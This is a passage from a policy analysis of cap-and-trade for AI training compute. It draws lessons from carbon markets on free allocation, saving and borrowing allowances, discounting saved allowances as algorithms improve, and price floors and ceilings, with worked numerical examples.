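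If the 2038 date becomes law, some industries will have received free allowances for more than three decades. Recipients have a strong reason to defend them, and a legal deadline has not been enough to end them. A compute authority that starts with free allocation should expect to keep it longer than it plans.

A compute-allowance scheme could copy the investment condition, so that a developer with 100 free allowances, worth €360 million, would have to spend €360 million on safety research. This would cost the developer as much as buying the allowances at auction only if all the spending were new. A company that already planned to spend €200 million on safety would count that money towards the requirement and spend only €160 million more.

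### The race for a larger baseline

Grandfathering gives firms a reason to use more compute before the cap begins. Suppose three developers use 60, 30 and 10 units a year. The authority announces that it will issue 100 free allowances a year in proportion to next year's use. The largest developer raises its use to 80 units and the others don't change theirs. Total use is now 120 units, and the largest developer's share of the allowances is 66.7% instead of 60% for as long as the authority bases them on that year's use.

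At the earlier prices, 20 extra units cost €28 million in chip time. The extra 6.7 allowances are worth €24 million a year, so the developer recovers its money in about 14 months. If the baseline lasts five years, the developer receives allowances worth €120 million for its €28 million and keeps any models it trained.

A small developer gains even more from the same increase, because little of the growth in the total comes at the expense of its own share. The rule is:

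gain in share = extra use × (1 − old share) ÷ (old total + extra use)

If the smallest developer adds 20 units instead, its share rises from 10% to 25%. The extra 15 allowances are worth €54 million a year. The largest developer probably has more idle chips, but every developer has a reason to increase its use. If all three do so by a third, their total rises to 133 units but their shares remain 60%, 30% and 10%, so they have paid for extra compute without gaining any allowances. The authority has encouraged a burst of training just before its cap starts, and if it bases the cap on the same year, the cap will also be looser.

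Using a year that ended before the announcement would prevent the race, but the figures would soon be out of date in such a fast-growing industry. Developers that had started or grown quickly since then would press the authority to update the figures.

Updating free allowances gives developers a new reason to use more compute. If they expect next year's allowances to depend on this year's use, every unit they use earns them part of a future allowance. The EU limits this effect by using a two-year rolling average of output and changing a company's allocation only when that average has moved by more than 15%. Companies can still gain by producing more, which is partly intended, because the EU wants its factories to keep producing. A compute authority, however, wants developers to limit their compute use.

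### Testing Bornstein and Bedi's formulas

Bornstein and Bedi support their scheme with a proof that companies use less compute under cap-and-trade. The proof assumes that a company's allocation is fixed, but under their allocation formula it depends on how much compute the company uses. Their scheme covers inference, although the algebra also works for training.

In their model, a company chooses x, the amount of compute it uses. The model's prediction error is x^(−k), so it falls as x rises, and k affects how quickly it falls. Each unit of compute costs a. The company keeps adding compute until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, which happens at:

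x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Cap-and-trade adds an allowance price, b. The company either buys an allowance for each extra unit or gives up the chance to sell one, so its cost per unit rises to a + b:

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The number of free allowances does not appear in this formula, as expected from Montgomery's result. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the company uses 10 units without a scheme and 7.07 units with one, a reduction of 29%.

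The model takes the price as given, but the proof holds only if the authority issues few enough allowances to keep the price above zero. Suppose every company is identical and the authority gives each of them 10 free allowances. At a price of 0.01, each wants to use 7.07 units and sell its remaining allowances. Nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and they all go back to using 10 units.

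Now suppose each unit of compute earns the company β free allowances. The company has to pay for only 1 − β of an allowance when it uses another unit, so b in the formula becomes b(1 − β):

| Allocation | Net allowance price per unit | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed | 0.01 | 7.07 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.005 | 8.16 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.001 | 9.53 |
| β = 1 | 0 | 10 |
| β = 1.25 | −0.0025 | 11.55 |

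In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, β is the benchmark (watts per FLOP) multiplied by the assistance factor and divided by the company's own watts per FLOP. At β = 0.9, the scheme reduces compute use by less than 5% instead of 29%. A company that exactly meets the benchmark, with an assistance factor of 1, has a β of 1 and no reason to use less compute. If it needs 20% less power than the benchmark, β is 1.25, and it has a financial incentive to use more compute than it would without the scheme. If next year's allocation depends on this year's use, as in a rolling average, the delay makes the free allowances worth slightly less, but the effect is similar.

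The formula rewards saving electricity, because a company with more efficient chips has allowances to sell. But the total number of allowances grows with companies' output. If computation quadruples in a year and the benchmark falls by 30%, the authority issues 2.8 times as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect a falling benchmark to reduce total FLOP. If companies' efficiency improves as fast as the benchmark falls, however, their allowances continue to cover the same share of their computation.

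An authority could fix the total and scale everyone's free allocation to fit, much as the EU does with a correction factor when free allocation reaches its limit. The price would then rise instead of the total. To hold the company in the example to 7.07 units at β = 0.9, the price b has to rise from 0.01 to 0.1. The company gets nine-tenths of its allowances free but pays ten times as much for each of the rest, so it spends the same as it would in a full auction at 0.01. Free allocation in proportion to use therefore leaves a group of identical companies no better off than an auction would.

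Using benchmarking for training would also require a measure of output. Steel is measured in tonnes, but there is no standard unit for a trained model. If the authority counted FLOP as output, it would reward companies for using more compute. If it counted scores on capability tests, it would give the most allowances to developers at the frontier, whose progress the cap is probably meant to slow. Revenue or customer requests would be easier to audit, but would favour companies that already have many users and might lead them to give their services away to earn allowances. Benchmarking therefore suits training compute poorly, and the realistic choice is between auctions and a fixed allocation based on a past year.

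### New entrants and academics

A fixed allocation is hardest on new and fast-growing developers. Suppose the three developers' shares stay at 60%, 30% and 10% while the cap grows to 300 allowances. The smallest receives 30, so if it wants to use 100, it must buy 70 for €252 million, probably from its two larger competitors. In an auction it would pay €360 million for all 100, but its competitors would also pay, and the money would go to the public.

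European governments held back some allowances for new plants, and a compute authority could do the same for new companies. If it reserved 5% of 1,000 allowances, those 50 would cover one training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, with 12 left over. An established company could set up a subsidiary to claim reserved allowances, so the authority would have to treat companies under common ownership as one. To keep people from founding companies just to collect and sell allowances, it could also forbid resale and require entrants to return any they don't use.

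Academics need far less compute. A reserve of ten allowances would cover 250,000 projects the size of the original Transformer experiments. If allowances sell for €3.6 million each, the authority would give up €36 million in auction revenue. If small runs need no allowances, most academics would not need the reserve. Many are held back more by a lack of chips than by a lack of permission, and the chip time needed to use ten allowances costs about €14 million. Money for chips would help them more than free allowances they can't afford to use.

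Bornstein and Bedi hope that smaller companies and academics will profit by selling allowances they save through efficiency. But their scheme gives allowances only to companies above a compute threshold, so universities would generally receive none. Selling surpluses would also favour large companies. A company that receives 1,000 allowances under its benchmark and needs 5% fewer has 50 to sell, while a small company that receives 10 and needs 20% fewer has two.

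Auctions treat old and new companies alike, although bidders still need money. The EU will auction every allowance in its separate market for heating and transport fuels, which starts in 2028. An authority that auctioned training allowances could sell them in small lots several times a year, so that a start-up would not have to raise the money for a whole year's allowances at once. It could also set a reserve price, below which it would not sell.

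### Using the revenue

EU auctions raised about €43 billion in 2025. Most of the money goes to national governments, and since 2023 they have had to spend all of it on climate and energy projects. The European Commission thinks this rule is not transparent or effective enough. Dwyer reports that only about 5% of the money directly helps industries such as steel, chemicals and fertilisers cut emissions. The July 2026 proposal would require governments to spend half of it on reducing emissions in the sectors the market covers, and the Parliament's committee wants three-quarters.

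Auction revenue could pay for the auditors in Christoph's proposal, the citizens' dividend in Plan A, safety research or chips for universities. At the earlier figure of €500,000 a year each, verifying 100 developers would cost €50 million, only 1.4% of the €3.6 billion that 1,000 allowances would raise.

Governments will also face pressure to return the money to developers. If they refund it in proportion to compute use, they weaken the price just as free allowances do. A refund of 90% of the allowance price on every unit has the same effect as a β of 0.9. Grants for safety research avoid this if the amount doesn't depend on how much a developer trains.

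Auction income can also change as sharply as the EU allowance price has. An inspectorate funded by auctions could lose most of its budget if the price fell, so fixed fees or general taxation would be a safer way to pay for inspections.

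## Saving allowances for later and borrowing from the future

Banking lets a developer keep an unused allowance and surrender it in a later year. Borrowing lets it cover this year's compute with an allowance from a future year's supply. Carbon markets usually allow banking and restrict borrowing. Banking and borrowing are both riskier for compute, because the amount of useful training an allowance permits changes from year to year.

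### Why carbon markets allow saving

A hypothetical industry would emit 100 million tonnes a year without a cap. The authority issues 90 million allowances this year and 70 million next year. Cutting the first tonne costs almost nothing, and the cost of cutting one more tonne rises by €1 for every million tonnes already cut that year. If companies can't save allowances, they cut 10 million tonnes this year for €50 million and 30 million tonnes next year for €450 million. If they can, they cut 20 million tonnes each year, save 10 million allowances for next year and pay €400 million in total instead of €500 million. They emit 160 million tonnes over the two years either way.

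Interest changes the result slightly. A company that keeps an allowance gives up the interest it could have earned by selling it, so it saves only if it expects the price to rise at least as fast. When many companies expect a faster rise, they all save, which pushes up today's price and lowers next year's. As long as companies hold saved allowances, the price therefore tends to follow:

price after t years = price today × (1 + r)ᵗ

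Here r is the interest rate. At 5%, companies in the example carry over 9.5 million allowances, and the price rises from €19.50 to €20.50. Without saving, the price would rise from €10 to €30.

Harold Hotelling worked out this rule in 1931 for exhaustible resources. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, extended the analysis to emission allowances that companies can move between years in either direction. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, added the ban on borrowing that applied in the US Acid Rain Program, a market in sulphur dioxide allowances. The program began in 1995 and became much stricter in 2000, so power companies had reason to save allowances in the early years. In Schennach's model, the price rises at the rate of interest until the saved allowances run out, and more slowly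 after that.

In the model, companies that expect pollution control to become cheaper save fewer allowances because they will need them less later, so the price falls and emissions are higher at first. Compute allowances differ because better algorithms make each saved allowance more productive.

### The allowances that expired in 2007

Companies in the EU ETS could save and borrow allowances during the 2005–2007 trial period, but they could not carry any over into 2008. Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, explain that almost every government banned carry-over from the start, and that France and Poland, which had planned to allow it, later banned it too. EU countries had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol from 2008. If factories had brought a large stock of old allowances into those years, sectors outside the market would have had to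 cut their emissions further to compensate.

The ban made it almost certain that the trial period would end in either a surplus or a shortage, as *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* points out. In a surplus, leftover allowances would be worthless. In a shortage, a company with one allowance too few would pay a €40 penalty and still owe an allowance from the next period. Alberola and Chevallier use a ratio devised by the economists Ellerman and Parsons to infer how likely traders thought a shortage was:

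chance of a shortage = price of a 2007 allowance ÷ (price of a 2008 allowance + €40)

In early April 2006, first-period allowances and allowances for 2008 both cost a little over €30, which implies a chance of about 43%. After the first emissions figures came out, first-period allowances cost about €15 and 2008 allowances about €20, which implies a chance of 25%. During 2007, the price of a first-period allowance fell below 20 cents, according to the French research institute Ifri, while 2008 allowances reached about €20. By then the implied chance was 0.3%.

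Alberola and Chevallier found statistical evidence that the French decision to ban carry-over helped lower the price of allowances. Over-allocation had created a surplus, and the ban made it worthless. A company that had cut its emissions in 2005 and kept its spare allowances to sell in 2007 got almost nothing for them. But the ban also kept the surplus out of the next period. When the EU allowed carry-over after 2012, the price stayed above zero, but almost two billion surplus allowances also stayed in the market.

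Banning carry-over would have another drawback for compute. Few factories burn extra fuel just to use up expiring carbon allowances, but a developer with expiring compute allowances probably has idle chips and a list of low-priority experiments, and would run those experiments in December. The ban could also discourage caution, because a developer that paused a run in November because of a worrying safety test result would lose the allowances for the rest of the run at the end of the year. Some right to save is therefore worth having, even if the cap's main purpose is to slow AI development.

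### How a saved allowance gains power

Saving a training-compute allowance increases the effective compute it permits, whereas a carbon allowance covers the same tonne of carbon dioxide whenever it is used. If effective compute per FLOP triples each year (g = 3), an allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP used four years from now yields 3⁴ = 81 times as much effective compute as it does today.

Suppose the authority wants to hold effective compute at 100 units a year, where one unit is the amount one allowance permits in the first year. It issues 100 allowances that year, and each year after that it issues a third as many as the year before. Developers save 20 of the first 100.

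| Years since the start | Allowances issued | Effective compute per allowance | Effective compute from the 20 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 9 | 180 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 27 | 540 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 81 | 1,620 |

If developers use all 20 saved allowances in the fifth year, four years after the start, they add 1,620 units of effective compute to a cap of 100, which is more than sixteen years' worth at once. Hardware wouldn't prevent this, because the 20 allowances cover the same number of FLOP as before and chips will have become cheaper.

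The size of the problem depends on g and on the path of the cap. If g is 1.5 and the cap falls to match, the 20 saved allowances would permit 101 units of work, or about one year's worth. If g is 10 and the cap falls to match, they would permit 200,000 units, or 2,000 years' worth. Saving is most dangerous under the strictest caps. If the authority instead issued 100 allowances every year, the saved ones would add only 20% to the fifth year's supply, and if the cap tripled every year, they would add 0.25%.

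### Waiting or training first

Developers will save allowances only if waiting is profitable. Suppose the 100th unit of effective compute that developers use in a year is worth €3.6 million after chip costs, and each further unit is worth €36,000 less than the one before. The authority issues 100 allowances this year and 33.3 next year, when each allowance will cover three times as much effective compute. Without saving, an allowance would cost €3.6 million this year and €10.8 million next year.

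Developers would save allowances if doing so could triple their money in a year. At 5% interest, they would save 19.4 allowances, enough to bring the price to about €4.3 million in the first year and €4.5 million in the second. They would use 80.6 units of effective compute in the first year and 158.2 in the second. Use in the second year would exceed the authority's target by 58%, and the total for both years would be about 239 units instead of 200.

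This calculation leaves out the advantage of being first. Suppose a developer could train a model with 20 allowances now or an equally good one with 6.7 allowances next year. If the allowance price stays at €3.6 million, waiting saves €48 million on allowances. It also saves about €22 million in chip time, since the developer needs a third of the computation and chips are cheaper. A company will train now if it expects to earn more than €70 million from a year's head start, which is a small sum for a leading developer with billions in revenue.

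More generally, waiting a year is profitable if a unit of effective compute keeps more than 1.05 ÷ 3, or 35%, of its value. AI capabilities have recently lost value faster than that. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. If that continued, most developers would use their allowances immediately. But the price fell so quickly because competitors kept releasing better and cheaper models. A cap that slowed them all would let existing models keep their value longer, making saving more attractive.

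Developers would also differ in how long they could wait, so an authority can't count on competition to keep the stock of saved allowances small. A start-up that has to show investors a product can't wait four years, but a company with large profits from other businesses can. While its rivals used their allowances on ordinary models, it could save its own for a single run that none of them could match.

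### The American two-for-one rule

Air pollution regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. Nitrogen oxides help to form smog in hot weather, so it matters when power stations emit them. From 1999 to 2002, north-eastern American states ran the NOx Budget Program, a market in summer emissions. The states worried that companies would save allowances for years and then use them all in one hot summer.

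The US EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) describes how the program penalized large banks of saved allowances. If total savings exceeded 10% of the summer's cap, companies could use only part of their savings at full value and had to surrender two allowances from the rest for each ton. In EPA's example, the cap is 300,000 allowances and companies have saved 35,000. Ten per cent of the cap is 30,000, so the share usable at full value is 30,000 ÷ 35,000, or 0.86. A company with 1,000 saved allowances can use 860 at full value and 140 at half value, which covers 930 tons.

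The bank kept growing anyway, from about 44,000 allowances after the first summer to 94,000 after the fourth, which was more than 40% of the cap. The share usable at full value fell from 50% in 2000 to 27% in 2002. Emissions stayed below the cap every summer, so the feared surge did not happen. But EPA concluded that the rule had little effect on emissions, and too much else was changing at the time to tell whether it influenced companies' decisions to save. A larger successor programme kept the rule, and the share usable at full value was 0.22 for the 2008 season, according to EPA's *NOx Budget Trading Program/NOx SIP Call*. At that share, 1,000 saved allowances cover 610 tons. EPA effectively replaced this programme in 2009.

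The rule complicated the market, but brokers still described trading as active. Saved allowances sold for about $150 to $250 less than new ones. Small industrial firms coped less well than power companies. They produced about 6% of emissions but surrendered roughly a quarter of the allowances that counted at half value, according to an EPA calculation that excluded allowances about to expire. Many owned a single plant, so they could not shift allowances between sites, and they had less trading experience.

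A two-for-one rule would be far too weak for compute. In the fifth year, it would cut the effective compute of the 20 saved allowances from 1,620 units to about 815, still eight years' worth. With g = 3, an allowance gains more effective compute in its first year of storage than the penalty removes, so the penalty would have to increase with each year of saving.

### Expiry dates and holding limits

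A simpler remedy is to make allowances expire. If developers could carry an allowance over for only one year, it would cover at most three times as much work as in its year of issue, instead of 81 times. The excess would still be large, because the 20 saved allowances would add 60 units to the next year's 100. If developers saved all 100 first-year allowances, they could use 400 units in the second year.

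Expiry limits the age of saved allowances but not their number. A developer can surrender its oldest allowances first and save the new ones, so it always has a stock less than a year old. Companies in the NOx Budget Program did something similar. When the states moved to the successor programme, they cancelled certain old allowances, including all those issued for 1999. Companies used almost all of the 1999 allowances beforehand, even when two counted as one, and fewer than 600 were left. Companies surrendered 26,500 allowances at half value between 2000 and 2002, and according to EPA they would otherwise have lost about 90% of them.

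A single expiry date would also cause a price collapse like the one in 2007 and the December rush to train. The authority could reduce both problems by issuing allowances every month, each valid for twelve months, so that only a small batch expired at a time.

Holding limits directly restrict how many allowances developers can save. The authority could limit the total carried over to 20% of the allowances it will issue in the coming year, and divide this limit among developers. In the earlier example, developers could then take 6.7 allowances into the second year, when these would permit 20 units of effective compute. As long as the authority cuts the cap in line with g, effective compute could never exceed 120 units in a year. A limit set at 20% of the first year's supply would not work, because it would stay at 20 allowances while the cap shrank.

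When EPA designed the successor programme in 1997, it considered limiting how much each plant could save, but kept the two-for-one rule because it preserved the incentive to cut emissions early. For compute, a holding limit would mainly hurt developers with unexpected delays. If a chip shipment arrived six months late, a developer whose unused allowances exceeded the limit would have to sell some, perhaps to the rival it was trying to catch. The authority would also have to count each company's subsidiaries together and apply the limit to banks and traders that hold allowances without training anything.

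### A ceiling on each run

A per-run ceiling would stop a developer from putting all its saved allowances into one model, but the ceiling would have to fall as algorithms improved to keep effective compute in check. Suppose no run may use more than five allowances. In the first year, a run at the ceiling has five units of effective compute. Four years later it has 405, and 20 saved allowances are enough for four such runs. To keep the largest run at five units, the authority would have to lower the ceiling to about 0.06 allowances.

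Developers could then use the 20 allowances for 324 runs at the new ceiling. None would be more powerful than the largest run of the first year, which may be what the authority cares about most. But developers would still have 1,620 units for experiments that could lead to better algorithms and training data. A ceiling therefore works best alongside a limit on saving, especially if the authority also wants to slow research.

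### Reducing a saved allowance's value with age

The most direct remedy is to reduce what a saved allowance covers by the same factor as algorithms improve:

allowances redeemed = allowances saved × (1/g)ᵗ

With g = 3, 20 allowances saved for four years would redeem for 20 ÷ 81, or about a quarter of an allowance. That quarter would cover 20 units of work, the same as the original 20 would have covered in the first year. Developers could move effective compute between years but not increase it by waiting. The rule would also reduce an allowance's coverage gradually, whereas an expiry date would end it all at once. If the authority applied the rule monthly, an allowance would lose about 9% of its coverage each month, so a developer that paused a run for two months would lose about 17%.

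Economists have long proposed exchange rates between allowances of different years. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, studied how firms would behave if they could freely save and borrow pollution permits. Firms prefer to put off costs, so free borrowing can lead them to pollute too much in the early years. Alberola and Chevallier describe the remedy as paying interest on saved permits and making borrowers repay more than they used. For compute, the same reasoning implies that savers should instead lose part of what they save, because each FLOP is more powerful when used later.

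Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, derived the best exchange rate for greenhouse gases. It depends on the harm an extra tonne does now compared with later, adjusted for how fast the gas leaves the atmosphere. For compute, an authority would similarly compare the harm an extra FLOP could do this year and next. A rate of 1/g assumes that harm is proportional to effective compute. If researchers are learning to make powerful models safer, a FLOP used later may do less harm than this rate assumes, and saved allowances should lose value more slowly. If models become dangerous quite suddenly above some level of capability, saved allowances should lose value faster.

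The greater difficulty is that nobody knows g precisely. The next table shows what happens if the authority assumes g = 3 and developers save 20 allowances for four years.

| True g | Effective compute after the reduction |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 units |
| 3 | 20 units |
| 10 | 2,469 units |

If the authority sets g too high, developers lose by saving, so they will use or sell their allowances promptly. If it sets g too low, saved allowances can still overwhelm the cap. If it is unsure, the authority should assume a high g, perhaps 10, even though this would remove most of the benefit of saving. At that rate, 20 allowances kept for a year would redeem for only two, and a developer that paused a run for two months would lose about a third of its coverage.

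Developers know their own algorithms better than the authority does, so a sudden increase in saving could mean that g is higher than the official estimate. It could also mean that they expect a tighter cap. To avoid changing the value of allowances that developers already own, the authority could fix each batch's reduction schedule at issue and apply new estimates only to later batches.

The other rules are still needed alongside this one, because even a perfect reduction would let developers save 100 units a year for four years and use 500 in the fifth. They would gain nothing in total by waiting, but the fifth year's training could still be much larger than the authority intended. The best combination is probably a reduction based on a high g, a holding limit to contain build-ups like this, and a ceiling on each run.

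### Borrowing

In a carbon market, borrowing helps companies through a bad year. If a cold winter raises emissions, they can use some of next year's allowances and cut back later. With compute, borrowing also seems to tighten the cap. If a developer borrows 20 allowances from next year, it gets 20 units of effective compute now and gives up 60 later.

The comparison holds only if the developer repays. When the cap is falling, the developer's debt grows quickly relative to the supply of new allowances. In the earlier example, 20 allowances are 20% of the first year's issue but 60% of the second year's. If the developer postpones repayment until the third year, the debt is 180% of that year's issue, so the developer could not repay it even by buying every new allowance.

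Borrowing would attract the developers least likely to repay. A company close to bankruptcy has little to lose, and one that expects its next model to be worth more than any penalty may decide in advance not to repay. The authority could ask for a deposit. If allowances cost €3.6 million each, a deposit of €72 million would cover a debt of 20 allowances. But if the price tripled before repayment, buying those allowances would cost €216 million.

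If a developer fails to return the allowances it borrowed, the authority can fine it or order it to stop running the model, but cannot undo the training. If the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), other people have copies and the order has little effect. Even if the developer returns every borrowed allowance, the model will still have arrived early, which matters if the cap exists to gain time.

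Borrowers also have a common interest in getting the rules relaxed. Alberola and Chevallier mention a worry from the early years of the EU ETS that companies might end a period owing so many allowances that it would complicate negotiations over the next cap. That worry is more serious when there are only a few large developers. If most of them were in debt at once, the authority would have to either halt much of the industry's training or forgive some of the debt, and the indebted developers would all lobby for forgiveness. Developers that expected the lobbying to succeed would borrow more in the first place.

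The case against borrowing is therefore stronger for compute than for carbon, and an authority should forbid it. Developers would still need to plan runs that continue past the end of the year, so the authority could sell some of next year's allowances in advance but let developers use them only for computation performed after 1 January. Before starting a ten-week run in December, a developer would then have to hold this year's allowances for the December part and next year's for the rest.

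## Price floors and ceilings

A cap fixes the number of allowances, so a change in demand changes only their price. Suppose an authority auctions 100 allowances for training compute, and each further allowance is worth €40,000 less to developers than the one before. In an ordinary year the hundredth allowance is worth €3.6 million, and that becomes the price. It might be worth only €1.2 million if investors lose interest in AI, or €7.2 million if a discovery makes training more profitable. The price would be six times as high in the second case as in the first, although developers would use 100 allowances in both.

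An authority can limit how far allowance prices move by setting a floor and a ceiling, together called a price collar. It sells fewer allowances when the price would otherwise fall below the floor, and more when it would rise above the ceiling. Developers can then plan around a known range of prices, but nobody knows in advance how much compute they will use.

### Taxes, caps and mixtures

A tax fixes the cost of carrying on with an activity and leaves the total uncertain, while a cap fixes the total and leaves the cost uncertain, as Pizer explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997). If an authority knew every firm's costs, it could get the same result with either. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which is better when it has to estimate them. For compute, the result is:

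advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (C − H) ÷ 2C²

Here C is how fast the value of an extra unit of training falls as developers train more, and H is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. The average squared error in the authority's estimate of the value of an extra unit is σ².

In the example, C is €40,000 per unit, and the authority is equally likely to estimate the value €2 million too high or too low. If every unit does the same harm, H is zero and a tax is better by €50 million on average, because under a tax developers train more when training is worth more. If H is €120,000, meaning the harm from an extra unit rises by that amount with each unit, a cap is better by €100 million on average.

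The formula assumes that value and harm vary independently. In a footnote, Weitzman shows that a cap performs better relative to a tax when they rise together, which seems likely for compute. A better algorithm makes each FLOP more profitable and, if it leads to more dangerous models, more harmful too. Suppose that whenever the value per unit rises or falls by €2 million, the harm per unit does the same. In the example where every unit does the same harm, the advantage then switches from €50 million for the tax to €50 million for the cap, because under a tax developers would train most in the years when training did most harm. The case for a cap would be stronger still if harm jumped at some level of capability.

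Weitzman also credits prices with shifting cutbacks to the firms that can make them most cheaply, but trading gives a cap the same advantage.

An authority can also combine a tax with a cap. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) describes a scheme in which the authority issues a fixed number of permits, sells more if the price reaches a ceiling and buys permits back if the price falls to a floor. *Quantities with Prices* (2022) extends this to a supply that rises steadily with the price. A compute authority might supply 80 allowances if the price is €2 million, 90 if it is €3 million and 100 if it is €4 million. Such a schedule can follow the estimated harm more closely than a single tax or a single cap.

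### How an authority enforces the two prices

The usual price floor is an auction reserve price, below which the authority refuses to sell. Developers can still trade with each other for less. If they already hold more allowances than they need, they can sell the surplus below the floor, and nobody will buy at the auction. To maintain a firm floor, the authority must buy allowances back, which requires a budget.

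The authority should cancel any allowances it doesn't sell. If it offers them again in later years, they will permit more effective compute, just as saved allowances do.

Under a hard ceiling, the authority sells as many allowances as anyone wants at a set price. A badly written penalty can have the same effect. If a compute law imposed a fine of €5 million per missing allowance and nothing else, few developers would pay more than that for an allowance. In the EU ETS, the penalty doesn't limit the price because a company that pays it still owes the missing allowance.

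In *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, Murray, Newell and Pizer (2008) proposed limiting the extra sales to a fixed pool called an allowance reserve. The authority releases the reserve when the price reaches a trigger. The ceiling is soft because the price can keep rising after the reserve runs out. The reserve can be taken from within the cap or added on top of it. California set aside part of its cap, whereas the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern and mid-Atlantic United States, adds allowances to its cap.

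### Two American markets

California's carbon market started with an auction price floor of a little over $10, which rises each year by 5% plus inflation. For 2013–2020 the state also held back 121.8 million of its 2,508.6 million allowances, to sell in equal parts at $40, $45 and $50. Prices stayed far below those levels. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015, with later revisions) reports that the price averaged 67 cents above the floor in the 21 auctions through 2017, and that five auctions left some allowances unsold.

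In 2017 the legislature extended the market to 2030 and added a hard price ceiling, which stood at $95 in 2025. Capitol Weekly's *Cap and invest and environmental integrity*, an opinion piece, objects that the ceiling meant the cap was no longer binding. It also reports that a 2023 study for the state's regulator forecast that prices would reach the ceiling as early as 2025. But the November 2025 auction closed at $28.32, less than $3 above the floor.

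California and Québec's joint auction in February 2026 cleared at the price floor of $27.94 (California Air Resources Board, *California and Quebec release summary results from 46th joint cap-and-invest allowance auction*, 2026). By November the price had risen to $32.88 (Ministère de l'Environnement, *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction*, 2026). Prices in Washington State's separate market have been close to their upper limit. The June auction there cleared less than $1 below the price that would have released reserve allowances (Carbon Pulse, *Q2 Washington auction clears at less than $1 below APCR trigger*, 2026).

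In September 2011, RGGI offered 42.2 million allowances and sold only 7.5 million, at the minimum price of $1.89 (*10 States Complete 13th Regional Auction of CO2 Allowances* (2011)). The states later cut the cap because prices stayed low. They also added a trigger price above the floor, $8.41 in 2026, and withhold some allowances when the price falls below it.

The price is now far above RGGI's soft ceiling. In 2025 the first auction used up the whole year's reserve, and by September the price was $22.25, against a trigger price of $17.03, according to Potomac Economics' *Auction 69 Market Monitor Report* (2025). In March 2026 RGGI offered about 18.2 million allowances. Bidders wanted more than that at the new trigger price of $18.22, so the states released the year's entire reserve of over 7.8 million. The price still reached $24.99, according to RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report*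 (2026).

The June auction had no reserve left and cleared at $35, almost twice the trigger price (RGGI, 2026). The price rose to $37.65 in September, even though Virginia's return to the market had brought a small extra reserve of 1.1 million allowances (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*).

Traders had started to bet on what the states would do next. On 8 May RGGI said it was monitoring the market, and the price fell to $37 because traders feared an intervention, according to Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2026). It climbed back to about $45 before the June auction because traders concluded that the states had few ways to lower prices that year. After the auction, the states said they would consider further measures. Rules they had already announced will increase the supply of reserve allowances from January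 2027.

### The British tax and the EU's second market

Britain introduced its carbon price floor in 2013 by charging power stations a tax on top of the price of their EU allowances. The government planned for the total to rise from about £16 a tonne in 2013 to £30 in 2020. But EU allowances stayed cheap, so the tax needed to make up the difference kept growing, and from 2016 the government froze it at £18. After that the policy no longer really set a floor, because power stations paid the allowance price plus £18, whatever the allowance price was.

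The tax helped cut coal's share of British electricity from about 40% in 2012 to 2% in 2020. But every tonne of emissions British power stations saved left an allowance for someone else in the EU market. If one country in a compute treaty taxed training on top of a shared cap, its developers would train less and leave more allowances for developers elsewhere.

The EU's second market, for road transport and heating fuels, will have a soft ceiling when it starts in 2028. Under the 2023 law, if the price stays above €45 (in 2020 prices) for two months, the EU releases 20 million allowances from a reserve. That is only about 2% of a year's supply, so it could slow a price rise but probably not hold the price at €45. The EU also releases 50 million allowances if the price doubles within months, or 150 million if it triples. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed larger releases at the €45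 trigger.

### Why prices end up at the limits

Borenstein and colleagues tested whether California's low prices were predictable. Using only information available before the market opened, they estimated how much companies might emit without a carbon price and how far they would cut emissions at different prices. They then used these estimates to calculate the likely price.

| Market | At or near the floor | In between | At the upper triggers, the ceiling or above |
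|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2013–2020 | 94.8% | 1.2% | 4% |
| The same, without other climate policies | 79.4% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| California extended to 2030 | 46% | 20% | 34% |

The first result is partly due to a generous cap. But even the cap most likely to produce a price between the floor and the ceiling would have had less than a 9% chance of doing so. Emissions depend on the economy and the weather, which nobody can forecast well over eight years. Companies respond little by comparison to any politically acceptable carbon price, so their response can rarely close the gap between emissions and the cap. Other policies weaken the response further, because a company that must already buy renewable electricity can't cut the same emissions again when the carbon price rises. Legal Planet's *Pricing Carbon* concludes that a market with a price floor and ceiling works like a carbon tax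 set at one or the other, except that nobody knows in advance which.

California's price of $32.88 lies between the limits, but it is still consistent with the forecast because companies can save allowances. Today's price therefore depends on what they expect an allowance to be worth later. If they think the price could eventually reach either limit, they will pay something in between now. If compute allowances covered less compute as they aged, as the last section recommends, saving would do less to keep the price between the limits, and the price could move to one of them much faster.

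### One auction with a cap of 100

Now suppose the compute authority adds a price floor of €2 million and a ceiling of €6 million to its auction of 100 allowances. In the last column of the table, a reserve of ten extra allowances replaces the hard ceiling.

| Demand | No price limits | Floor and hard ceiling | Floor and reserve of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 sold at €1.2 million | 80 sold at €2 million | 80 sold at €2 million |
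| Ordinary | 100 sold at €3.6 million | 100 sold at €3.6 million | 100 sold at €3.6 million |
| Strong | 100 sold at €7.2 million | 130 sold at €6 million | 110 sold at €6.8 million |

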